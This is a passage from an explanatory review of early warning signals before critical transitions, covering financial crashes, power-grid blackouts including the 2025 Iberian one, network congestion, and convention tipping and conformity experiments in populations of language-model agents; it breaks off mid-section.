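The signs of the trends change from crisis to crisis and often with the length of the record. To judge the trends, Diks and colleagues built 1,000 artificial price records by adding up randomly drawn daily returns. This comparison suits a market because it tests whether the trend is larger than a random walk would produce. With a third indicator, mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, they ran 36 tests. Two gave a p-value below 0.05, about as many as expected by chance.

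One of the two results, for mutual information in the TED spread, was spurious. The method sorts values into ten equally wide bins, and a short burst of extreme values in the first half of the record had distorted this. Correcting for it lowered tau from 0.77 to −0.14. Only the rise in autocorrelation before Black Monday remained, with a probability of 4.5 per cent, and it becomes a fall if the record covers 500 days instead of 200.

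The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Before 2008, the standard deviation of the S&P 500 fell over the shorter record and rose over the longer one, and Guttal and colleagues used an even longer record. According to a literature survey by Wen and others, Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti (2016), in *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?*, also found a signal in variance but not in autocorrelation. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets*, which treats markets as networks and looks for instability in their structure, is more favourable to early warning signals.

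### Currency trading every 15 seconds

Daily prices may be too coarse to show early warning signals. Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, examined the exchange rates of the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the yen, where large moves are frequent enough to count. They looked for significant rises in autocorrelation, variance and low-frequency power, and required each indicator to end at a high level. The best sampling interval was 15 to 30 seconds. The signals became unreliable at intervals beyond about two minutes, and most disappeared above ten minutes. Signals appeared up to three days before the Australian dollar's steepest fall, on 6 October 2008.

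The study also compared what happened after a signal with what happened without one, which few studies of markets do. It defined a large move as one in the top 5 per cent. Such a move was between 1.73 and 11.93 times as likely if a signal had ended within the previous 0.9 days, depending on the indicator and the currency pair. In most cases, more than 10 per cent of signals were followed by a large move, so a large majority could still have been false alarms.

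The signals therefore carry some information, but it need not come from slowing down. Market volatility comes in clusters, with large moves tending to follow large moves, so a rise in variance would predict them even in a market with no threshold. Wen and colleagues didn't compare their signals with an ordinary volatility forecast. They judged significance against shuffled residuals, which are easy to beat because they have no autocorrelation. They also tuned the settings on the same data. The highest ratio, 11.93, came from variance in the Australian dollar between 2005 and 2010. But the same indicator had no advantage in about a third of randomly chosen 250-day periods from that record, so much of its success probably came from a few turbulent months.

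### A formula that dates the crash

Another school looks for a pattern in how prices rise. Suppose investors imitate one another, so a higher price makes the price grow faster. In the simplest case, dP/dt = P², a price that starts at 1 doubles after half a year, again after another quarter of a year, and again after another eighth. It becomes infinite after one year. A real price cannot become infinite, so the growth has to end before that date, called the critical time t_c.

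The log-periodic power law, which Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette introduced in 2000 according to *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025), builds on this idea:

ln P = A + B·(t_c − t)^α + C·(t_c − t)^α · cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) + φ)

With B negative and α between 0 and 1, the second term makes the price rise ever more steeply until t_c. The third term adds oscillations that speed up as t_c approaches, with each successive peak closer to t_c by a factor of exp(2π/ω). Feigenbaum's *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* gives a fit to the S&P 500 before Black Monday with ω = 5.965, so the factor is about 2.9. A peak 1,000 days before t_c would then be followed by others about 350, 120 and 40 days before it. The critical time in this fit is 20 October 1987, one day after the crash, but the analyst already knew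 the date of the crash.

The formula has seven parameters. Once t_c, α and ω are fixed, ordinary linear regression gives the rest, because the cosine with its phase φ is a sum of a plain cosine and a plain sine. The analyst therefore has to search over only three. Researchers repeat the fit on many stretches of the record and discard fits that fail certain conditions. *The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market* (2021) describes one such condition, for a stretch from t₁ to t₂:

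(ω/π)·ln((t_c − t₁)/(t_c − t₂)) ≥ 2.5

This amounts to at least one and a quarter oscillations, which isn't much evidence of a repeating pattern when the analyst can choose their speed, size and phase. *Financial bubbles* (2014) presents the model favourably but urges extreme care to avoid fits that look good by chance. The model's confidence indicator is the share of stretches that pass all the conditions.

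### Sealed forecasts

The model's proponents, to their credit, tested it on forecasts made in advance. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009), they wrote forecasts for four assets and at first published only a digital fingerprint of each document, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the text. Six months later they released the documents, including those whose forecasts had failed. Each forecast gave a period in which the bubble should end with 60 per cent probability, and a longer one with 90 per cent probability.

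The researchers judged two of the four forecasts successful. Gold fell 13 per cent, starting well within the narrower window. Brazil's index fell 11 per cent about two weeks after the wider window had closed, but they counted this forecast as a success because the index had stopped growing inside the window. A European bond index had already slowed before the forecast, and only 11 of the 619 stretches of its data they tested had produced a valid fit, compared with 69 of 212 for Brazil. Cotton fell 12 per cent and then rebounded, so they left that case open.

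A second round of forecasts, by Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), covered seven assets. In the third and largest round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles in November 2010 and gave end dates for 25. When they scored the forecasts in May 2011, at least 15 of the 25 dates received the best of three marks and at least three received the worst. But they called the marks "somewhat subjective", and a bubble could end in a crash or merely in slower growth.

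The number of independent successes is also much smaller than 15. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data, and most of the windows opened around that date. A single worldwide fall could therefore confirm many forecasts. The experiment also didn't judge assets without a forecast by the same criteria, so it can't show how often a randomly chosen asset would have passed. Without that comparison, its second hypothesis, that the forecasts are more reliable than chance, remains untested.

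Tests on past crashes have been less favourable. Feigenbaum found that the oscillations before October 1987 were not statistically significant without the last year of data. Sornette and Johansen replied, in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, that the last year is the most important part because the pattern is strongest near the critical time. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it implies that the pattern gave no reliable warning a year ahead. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) fitted the formula to the periods before 11 crashes of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven of the fits had parameters within the ranges that proponents had specified, although the fit could have predicted the 2008 crash.

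Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, attribute several of the disputes to the method's rapid development. That development is partly why the method is hard to assess, since a method that keeps changing never builds up a long record. It was still changing in 2025, when *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles* combined the formula with machine learning to guide trading. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) applies the formula to the Iranian market's crash of 2020 and its bubble of 2023, but these two episodes can't provide a false-alarm rate.

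### Lending between Dutch banks

A crisis may show in the pattern of loans between banks before it shows in prices. *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks* (Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli, 2013) examined 44 quarterly snapshots of the Dutch interbank network from 1998 to 2008. A link meant an exposure above 1.5 million euros with a maturity of less than a year, according to the follow-up *Economic networks in and out of equilibrium* (2013). The number of banks, the number of links and their density showed nothing unusual as the crisis began.

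Squartini and colleagues then counted pairs of banks that lent to each other in both directions, and compared the count X with its expected value in a random network:

z = (X − expected X) / standard deviation of X

The result depends on what the random network preserves. If it preserves only the number of banks and links, z stays roughly level until 2007 and drops abruptly in 2008. But two banks that each trade with nearly everyone will almost certainly lend to each other, so a few large banks create many two-way links by themselves. When the random network also preserves each bank's number of incoming and outgoing links, z is small through 2004, changes sign at the start of 2005 and moves steadily away from zero until the crisis.

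Three years is a useful lead time, and anyone with the full data could compute z each quarter without later data. But regulators often have only each bank's totals and reconstruct the network from them. Squartini and colleagues show that this reconstruction hides the signal because it assumes away the deviations that z measures.

The evidence comes from a single crisis, and the researchers divided the record into phases after it was over. They also report an excess of one-way lending loops among three banks between 2000 and 2004 as an earlier precursor. From 2005 these loops were unusually rare. If an excess and then a shortage both count as signs of the same crisis, few patterns would have counted as reassuring. The 2005 change is more convincing because it appears in pairs of banks as well as in groups of three. It still needs to be tested on other countries, including ones that had no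 crisis.

### Indicators for policymakers

Economists who advise governments have usually cared less about the mechanism and more about counting errors. In the signals approach, which Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart developed in the late 1990s for currency and banking crises, an indicator such as exports or foreign reserves gives a signal when it crosses a threshold. The signal is good if a crisis follows within a set period, such as two years. The analyst picks the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the detection rate. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

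odds of a crisis after a signal = odds before / noise-to-signal ratio

With a base rate of 5 per cent, an alarm with a ratio of 0.5 raises the probability of a crisis to about 10 per cent, and one with a ratio of 0.2 raises it to about 21 per cent. But choosing the alarm with the lowest ratio can mean choosing one that misses most crises. An alarm that catches 10 per cent of crises with 1 per cent false alarms has a ratio of 0.1, while one that catches 70 per cent with 14 per cent false alarms has a ratio of 0.2.

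The credit-to-GDP gap, another indicator of this kind, is the amount by which the ratio of private credit to GDP exceeds its long-run trend. Under the Basel III banking rules, regulators use it as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital. The estimated trend depends on where the record ends, so a fair test must use the trend as estimated at the time. For both indicators, a threshold that separates past crises from calm years may also fail to separate future ones. Diks and colleagues write that earlier statistical warning models, several of them more elaborate, had limited ability to warn of the 2008 crisis.

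### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that their measure of order flow, VPIN, had given warning. It divides trading into batches of equal volume, estimates how far purchases and sales differ in each, and averages the differences over recent batches:

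VPIN = average of |volume bought − volume sold| / volume per batch

A high VPIN should mean that traders with better information are all on one side, which may drive away the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed the warning in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that VPIN peaked after the crash rather than before it, and that it predicted volatility mainly because it rises mechanically with trading activity. As with the currency signals, a new indicator has to predict more than current trading and volatility already do, and VPIN did not.

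### The records side by side

The most useful common measure is how often an event followed an alarm, compared with how often one followed an alarm placed at a random time. This can be calculated for only some of the studies.

| Indicator | Event | Alarms followed by the event | Randomly timed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance and low-frequency power of the Dow (Guttal and colleagues) | One of eight crises within a year | 7 of 16 | About 1 of 16 |
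| The same | One of four major crashes within a year | 3 of 16 | 0.6 of 16 |
| Currency indicators (Wen and colleagues) | Move in the top 5 per cent, within a day | Over 10 per cent in most cases | About 5 per cent |
| Log-periodic formula, third round (Woodard and colleagues) | End of a bubble near the forecast date | At least 15 of 25 | Unknown |

Rising variability has the best record, but the first two rows depend on a threshold and a list of crises that the researchers chose with hindsight over the whole century. Even if the rate of 7 in 16 held up in the future, more than half of the alarms would be followed by a year without a crisis. A bank supervisor could reasonably respond to an alarm by asking banks for somewhat more capital, which costs little if the alarm is false. An investor who sold everything at each alarm would come out ahead only if the crashes were deep and came soon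 after the alarms.

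## Power grids and other engineered networks

Power grids are a good place to check what early warning indicators measure, because the equations that govern a grid are well known, whereas nobody can write down those of a stock market. Engineers also have detailed data from instruments called synchrophasors, which record voltages across the grid 30 to 60 times a second, with satellite time stamps that make distant readings comparable.

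### One generator on a long line

A generator's rotor turns in step with the grid but slightly ahead of it, by an angle δ. Steam or water drives the rotor with power P, and the line carries away an amount that depends on the angle:

M·d²δ/dt² + D·dδ/dt = P − P_max·sin δ

Engineers call this the swing equation. M is the rotor's inertia, D its damping and P_max the most power the line can carry. For any P below P_max, the rotor has a stable equilibrium at an angle below 90 degrees and an unstable one above 90 degrees. As P rises, the two angles approach each other, and at P = P_max they meet in a fold. If P rises further, the rotor speeds up and falls out of step with the grid.

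Close to the stable angle δ₀, the generator behaves like a heavy object on a spring of strength K = P_max·cos δ₀, which weakens to zero at the fold. A small deviation swings back and forth as it dies away:

e(t) ∝ exp(−γt)·cos(ωt), with γ = D/(2M) and ω = √(K/M − γ²)

The load affects the frequency of the swings but not γ, the rate at which they decay. Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions*, studied a generator with a fold at 500 megawatts. Solving the equation with their values gives the following:

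| Power (MW) | Decay rate (per second) | Swings per second | Autocorrelation at 0.1 s | Variance of the angle, steady shocks | Variance, shocks proportional to power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.71 | 1.9 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 26 |
| 480 | 0.71 | 1.3 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 81 |
| 499 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 15 | 386 |

The autocorrelation rises because the swings become slower, not because they take longer to die out. An analyst who applied the usual formula, ρ = exp(−aΔ), would wrongly conclude that the recovery rate had fallen from 24 to 0.7 per second. The actual rate stays at 0.71 per second and begins to fall only within 0.1 per cent of the fold. The autocorrelation is still a useful warning, but only if it is measured at a suitable interval. Ghanavati and colleagues chose about a quarter of the shortest swing period. At an interval of 0.3 seconds, the autocorrelation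 first falls and then rises.

The last column describes their model, in which flicker in the grid's voltage disturbs the generator in proportion to the power the generator sends. Between 100 and 400 megawatts, the variance rises 26-fold. The stronger disturbances multiply it by 16, and the weaker restoring force multiplies it by only 1.6.

Voltage can give a warning without any slowing down. Take a generator that feeds a single load through a line without losses. If p is the load as a share of the most the line can deliver, and the load draws no reactive power (the part of the flow that shuttles back and forth and pushes voltages up or down), the voltage V at the far end, relative to the generator's, is

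V² = (1 + √(1 − p²))/2

The curve steepens towards p = 1, so the same random change in load moves the voltage about seven times as far at p = 0.8 as at p = 0.2. The variance is 53 times as large, but the autocorrelation stays at zero because the voltage follows the load instantly. In a similar model, Ghanavati and colleagues found that voltage variance rose steadily while the recovery rate didn't change.

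Other variables gave poorer warning. In a model with a generator, a load and a large outside grid, the variance of the rotor angle could shrink almost to zero and then rise sharply just before the threshold. When a second generator replaced the outside grid, the autocorrelation of rotor speed rose in one generator and fell in the other.

### What survives measurement noise

In *Identifying Useful Statistical Indicators of Proximity to Instability in Stochastic Power Systems*, Ghanavati, Hines and Lakoba (2014) looked for usable signals in a 39-node model of the New England grid. They raised all loads together until the grid began to oscillate, at a Hopf bifurcation just short of voltage collapse. They calculated the variance at every node by solving the covariance equation for networks, which took 0.08 seconds, compared with about 24 hours for repeated simulations.

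Without measurement noise, voltage variance at several nodes rose clearly once the load was within 10 to 15 per cent of the threshold. Measurement noise of 1 per cent of the voltage hid most of this warning. At many nodes the measured variance fell, because the noise was proportional to the voltage, which was dropping.

Changing loads cause mostly slow fluctuations, while the noise covers all frequencies up to 30 hertz. Keeping only frequencies between 0.1 and 2 hertz therefore removes about 94 per cent of the noise variance. Ghanavati and colleagues then measured how well each indicator could distinguish a grid at 95 per cent of its threshold load from one at 80 per cent. They scored each indicator by adding its false-alarm rate to its missed-detection rate, and treated scores above 0.3 as too poor to use.

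Voltage variance gave a useful warning near large loads but not at generators, where regulators hold the voltage so steady that measurement noise hides the remaining fluctuations. Current variance worked on almost every line, while current autocorrelation worked on lines near generators, particularly generators with little inertia. Voltage autocorrelation near loads also rose, but this was largely an artefact of measurement noise. Noise lowers the measured autocorrelation, as it does in the early Atlantic temperature records, but it has less effect as the true fluctuations grow. The rise therefore adds almost no information beyond the variance.

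In another test, Ghanavati and colleagues disconnected a capacitor that supported the voltage at one node, then adjusted a transformer until the voltage looked normal again. The grid was now much closer to its limit, but an operator reading the average voltage would hardly have noticed. The variance of the current rose most in three lines near the weakened node, so in this case the indicator added information that the average voltage did not show. But the variance fell in one line beside that node, and the comparison required earlier measurements from the same grid in a normal state. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) uses a model of the network to decide how to combine many such measurements.

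### The blackout of August 1996

On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into five parts. According to *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007), a long cascade of failures disconnected 7.5 million customers and 30 gigawatts. In *Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data* (2012), Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth tested whether a single stream of measurements could have given warning.

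Researchers first simulated two small grids under rising load, removed slow trends, and computed variance and autocorrelation in a two-minute moving window. Both indicators rose minutes before the threshold. For the larger grid, with three generators and nine nodes, they simulated 120 runs, used 100 to fit a formula for the time remaining, and tested it on the other 20. The estimates were good near the transition. But every run ended in a transition, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. The load also grew by 21 to 27 per cent a minute in every run, so the formula reflects how long a grid lasts at that pace. Total demand on a real grid normally changes far more slowly.

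The data for the real blackout came from scanned printed charts of about ten minutes of frequency measurements from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the north-western United States. Autocorrelation and variance both rose in each of the last four minutes. Kendall's tau was between 0.43 and 0.85 for autocorrelation and between 0.58 and 0.93 for variance. The formula fitted to the nine-node grid would have predicted the blackout three minutes ahead.

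This evidence is weaker than it looks. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues computed tau separately for each minute and used the ordinary significance test, although even the first and last windows in that minute share half their data. They also note that line failures make the record jump and that their method doesn't remove these jumps. Since the blackout followed a chain of failures, part of the rise may reflect those earlier failures. They had no comparable record from an ordinary afternoon, and they say that a working alarm would first need to be calibrated on historical data.

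### Switching on a brake

Grid engineers can run the equivalent of a pulse experiment instead of relying only on random fluctuations. At the Chief Joseph substation in Washington State, the Bonneville Power Administration has a resistor that can absorb about 1,400 megawatts. Switching it on for about half a second sends a swing through the western grid, and synchrophasors record how the swing dies away.

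Engineers usually describe the result by the damping ratio:

ζ = γ/√(γ² + ω²)

At a damping ratio of 5 per cent, each peak is 73 per cent as high as the one before, and a swing with a four-second period halves in about 9 seconds. At 1 per cent, each peak is 94 per cent as high, and the swing takes about 44 seconds to halve. At zero, the Hopf bifurcation, the swings no longer die away.

The damping ratio can mislead if the danger is a fold. In the generator above, it rises from about 5 per cent at 100 megawatts to 18 per cent at 499, because the swings slow down while their decay rate stays the same. An engineer who watched only this ratio would think the generator was getting safer. The recorded swing also shows the frequency, and a falling frequency would reveal the weakening spring.

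### Why a cascade can come without warning

Suppose two identical parallel lines carry that generator's output of 300 megawatts. The limit is 500 megawatts, the autocorrelation at 0.1 seconds is 0.23, and nothing suggests danger. Then a tree brings down one line. The limit drops to about 250 megawatts, and the generator no longer has a stable angle. Its control parameter has jumped across the fold without passing through the range in which the indicators rise.

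Protective relays create another kind of threshold by disconnecting a power station when the voltage crosses a fixed limit, to prevent damage to equipment. Suppose the limit is 435 kilovolts and the voltage has a standard deviation of about 2 kilovolts. If the average voltage rises from 420 to 430 kilovolts, its distance from the limit falls from about 7.5 standard deviations to 2.5. The average voltage is a better warning here than the variance or recovery rate, which may stay the same because the relay has no effect until it acts.

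If each failure in a power grid causes λ others on average, with λ below 1, a single initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − λ) failures in total, which is 2 for λ = 0.5 and 10 for λ = 0.9. Estimating λ requires records of past failures, because the small fluctuations between them may not reveal it. Having few small blackouts doesn't necessarily mean that the risk of large ones is low. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* argues that some ways of suppressing small blackouts could eventually make large ones more likely.

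### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. According to Digital Substation, a cascade of about 90 seconds cut off 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. An official panel of 49 experts attributed the blackout to many interacting factors. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators among them.

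The earliest sign of the Iberian blackout appeared more than three hours before it. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the voltage in Spain became more variable from about 09:00, but didn't vary significantly until shortly after 10:30. Instruments all over the European grid then recorded two oscillations. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), the first lasted from 12:03 to 12:07 at 0.63 hertz, and the second from 12:19 to 12:21 at 0.2 hertz.

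The final voltage rise was much faster. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) gives about 418 kilovolts at 12:32:00 and 435.4 kilovolts at 12:33:16. Three seconds later the peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. The entire rise was shorter than the two-minute window that Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues used.

Each power station that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) explains that losing a station raised the voltage at neighbouring stations, pushing it towards the limit at which their relays would disconnect them too. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) attributes the first losses to voltage and the later ones to frequency leaving its safe range. The blackout of 2 July 1996 in the western United States began with the opposite problem, a shortage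 of reactive power in Idaho, according to Venkatasubramanian and Li's *Analysis of 1996 Western American Electric Blackouts*.

The oscillations gave a real warning half an hour ahead, but mainly of a danger other than overvoltage. Spanish operators responded by cutting exports to France and connecting 11 more transmission lines. By the swing equation, the extra lines made the grid safer because they raised P_max. The response damped the oscillations, but it also worsened the overvoltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026), which follows an analysis by Bialek, therefore names the uncontrolled rise in voltage as the cause, rather than the oscillations. This fits the panel's longer list of causes if the oscillations contributed through the operators' response to them.

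Critical slowing down of the voltage remains a conjecture. It would have made the voltage more variable, but so would larger disturbances, which the growth in renewable output and exports that morning could have caused. Testing the conjecture would require measuring how quickly the voltage recovered from disturbances through the morning and comparing this with similar spring days when nothing failed. Even a clear result might not have helped the operators much, because they could judge the remaining margin more directly by comparing the average voltage with the relays' fixed limits.

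### Congestion in computer networks

The internet also had collapses. In 1988, the engineer Van Jacobson reported that the transfer rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, had fallen from 32,000 bits per second to 40 in October 1986.

Data travel in packets, which queue when they arrive faster than a link can forward them. In the simplest model, packets arrive at random at rate λ, and the link handles μ per second on average. If u = λ/μ is the load, the number of packets in the system has mean u/(1 − u) and variance u/(1 − u)². Its relaxation time is 1/(√μ − √λ)². For a link that handles 1,000 packets a second:

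| Load | Average number of packets | Standard deviation | Relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.4 | 0.012 s |
| 90% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.38 s |
| 99% | 99 | 99.5 | 40 s |

The queue recovers more slowly from disturbances as the load approaches capacity. But its average length grows almost as fast as the standard deviation, so an operator who already watches the length learns little from its fluctuations.

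The collapse can also begin well below full load. When a reply is late, the sending computer treats the packet as lost and sends it again. At 80 per cent load, a link can carry every packet once. If a burst of traffic causes delays and computers start sending everything twice, the load becomes 160 per cent and the queue can't clear, even after the burst ends. Just before the burst, the relaxation time would have been only about 0.09 seconds. Jacobson's remedy was to make computers send more slowly when packets went missing, which removes the feedback instead of predicting when it will start.

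## Tipping points in simulated populations and among language-model agents

Engineers wrote the rules that computers on Jacobson's network followed when responding to congestion, and could change them, but nobody writes the rules for how language-model agents respond to each other. These agents are programs that use a large language model to choose their actions, and researchers have to measure how they respond. A population of them may not have a threshold. Most of the evidence that it can have one comes from models and experiments first designed for people.

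### Granovetter's threshold model and the naming game

In the threshold model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person joins in once enough others have. In a crowd of 100 people, for example, one might riot alone, another might join if one person is rioting, a third if two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone then ends up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, the first riots alone and nobody follows, although only one person's threshold has changed.

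Let r be the share of people already taking part and F(r) the share whose threshold is r or lower. Participation settles where

F(r) = r

In a large population this equation can have several solutions, some stable and some unstable. If people's thresholds slowly fall, a stable solution with few participants can vanish in a fold bifurcation, and participation jumps.

The naming game applies similar reasoning to conventions. Agents meet in random pairs and try to use the same word for something. In the classic version, the speaker picks a word it knows. If the listener knows it too, both forget all their other words; if not, the listener adds it to its list. Repeated meetings usually leave the whole population with one word, though no agent aims for that. To test how stable the convention is, researchers add a committed minority of agents that always use a different word. The critical mass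 is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention. With two words and random meetings, it is about 10 per cent in the classic game and as high as 40 per cent in other models.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found a critical mass of about 25 per cent in groups of people playing a similar game. Estimates from outside the laboratory vary much more. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) cites 30 to 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership and as little as 0.3 per cent for some linguistic and social changes.

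The critical mass can also depend on how long the observer waits. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates agents that copy the majority of their neighbours while committed agents move among them. In many configurations the committed minority's convention always took over eventually, so a critical mass for such a population is meaningful only with a stated time limit.

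### Conventions among language-model agents

Ashery and colleagues had populations of 24 language-model agents play the naming game with ten letters as the possible names. Each agent's prompt gave the rules and its last five interactions. Agents earned 100 points for matching their partner's letter and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt didn't mention a wider population, so nothing rewarded agreement beyond the current pair. Populations still settled on a single letter with each of the four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. They did so within 15 rounds with every model except the oldest Llama.

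Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when single agents showed no initial preference. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 agents chose M first 50.8 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The bias appeared once they had a history. An agent that failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this made M the stronger convention, so testing a single agent without a history would have missed the bias.

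Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents to populations that had already agreed on a convention. The critical mass, the share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention, ranged from 2 per cent for a weak convention among Llama 3 agents to a 67 per cent majority among Llama 2 agents. Among Llama 3.1 agents, the weaker convention collapsed without any committed agents. These figures are coarse. The 2 per cent was one agent among 48, and in a population of 24 each agent counts for about 4 percentage points. For most models, the convention also had to fall within 30 rounds, so a longer test might have given lower values.

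In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass in both directions for every pair of eight emotion words. They used a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the average state of the population, and checked its thresholds against simulations. In populations built on a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 per cent of agents was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. Another pair was fairly balanced, at 21 and 29 per cent. For a third pair, the population switched one way spontaneously, and no committed share could switch it back.

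The critical mass of 25 per cent found in human groups is therefore a poor guide to populations of agents. Even for a single model, the critical mass depends on which convention is in place and which one challenges it.

### Larger groups are more predictable

To study larger populations cheaply, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, first measured how a model responds to every possible history. With two words and a memory of five interactions, there are

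(4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365

possible histories, including an empty one. For each, they recorded the probability that the model would choose each word, and simulated agents then drew their words from these probabilities. The results closely matched those from populations of live models.

They tested eleven word pairs with four models. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with a hundred and all runs with a thousand. Beyond a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

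Chance matters less in large groups because random fluctuations in the share of agents using each word shrink roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. A few early coincidences can decide the outcome for ten agents but rarely for a thousand. For the same reason, a small population can abandon a stable convention through chance alone, as in a noise-induced transition, while a large one will usually keep it until the convention becomes unstable.

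Flint and colleagues, in their PNAS study, used a mean-field version of the model to calculate whether each convention was stable against small deviations. For most pairs, either both words were stable or only the stronger one was. For "less" and "more", neither word was stable in large Llama populations, so these populations never agreed on either. The researchers assumed that every agent ran on the same language model and could meet every other agent. They use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what single agents favour and what the group settles on, regardless of whether either choice is good for people.

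### The majority-force rule

Naming-game agents only know about their own past encounters. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, instead showed each agent a list of everyone's current opinion. At each step they picked one agent at random and asked it to choose between two options, with no reason to favour either. Let m be the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so that m = 0 is an even split and m = 1 is unanimity. The probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

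P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The curve is S-shaped, and a number called the majority force, β, sets its steepness. At β = 0, an agent is equally likely to choose either option. With a 60–40 split, an agent joins the majority 55 per cent of the time if β = 0.5 and 77 per cent of the time if β = 3. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-3.5 Turbo fitted the curve badly, because it sometimes went against small majorities.

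Physicists already knew this rule from the mean-field Ising model, which describes a magnet as many small spins, each pointing up or down and responding to the average of all the others. β corresponds to the inverse of the magnet's temperature. The match lets researchers use known results about magnets to predict when a group will agree, though it doesn't mean that language models work like magnets.

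In a large population, the average opinion settles where

m = tanh(βm)

For small m, the right-hand side is about βm, so as agents update, a small majority shrinks back to an even split if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. At β = 1 there is a pitchfork bifurcation, where one stable state becomes unstable and two new stable states appear on either side of it. As β rises above 1, the size of the stable majority increases continuously from zero, but quickly. At β = 1.1 the population already splits about 75–25. Recovery slows as β approaches 1, so the rule predicts an early warning signal.

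Unanimity takes a stronger majority force. When everyone agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about exp(−2β), so on average one agent in a group of N dissents per round of updates when

β = ½ ln N

To reach full agreement in a practical amount of time, a group of 50 agents needs a β of about 2, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. For most models, β fell as the group grew, and once it dropped below the required value, full agreement became so slow as to be practically impossible. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that this happens at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

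### Is critical group size a limit of perception?

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Itkin (2026) attributes the fall in β in larger groups to how well a model reads a long list of opinions. Nothing in the rule itself makes β fall. Agents recognized a 75–25 majority at every group size, but some models followed weak majorities less reliably as the list grew. When Itkin added the total for each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, β stopped falling. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, β didn't fall even without the totals, so those models had no critical group size.

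The experiment with the totals is good evidence that the fall comes from how an agent handles the list, but weaker evidence that the agent can't perceive the majority. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its answers didn't get worse as the group grew, and De Marzo and colleagues also found that list length made little difference to simple counting. GPT-4o may be able to identify the majority opinion but fail to use it when choosing its own.

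Itkin's critical sizes are also much larger, about 900 for GPT-4o compared with 80. Much of the gap could arise because Itkin defines the critical size as the point where β falls below 1 and no majority can last, rather than the point where unanimity becomes impractical. DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9 in all groups. By the equation above, a thousand such agents would hold a stable majority of about 97 per cent but would hardly ever be unanimous. Itkin also acknowledges that his method overestimates β in small groups.

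### Majorities that oppose the agents' own bias

Many real choices are not neutral. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extended the rule with a bias h:

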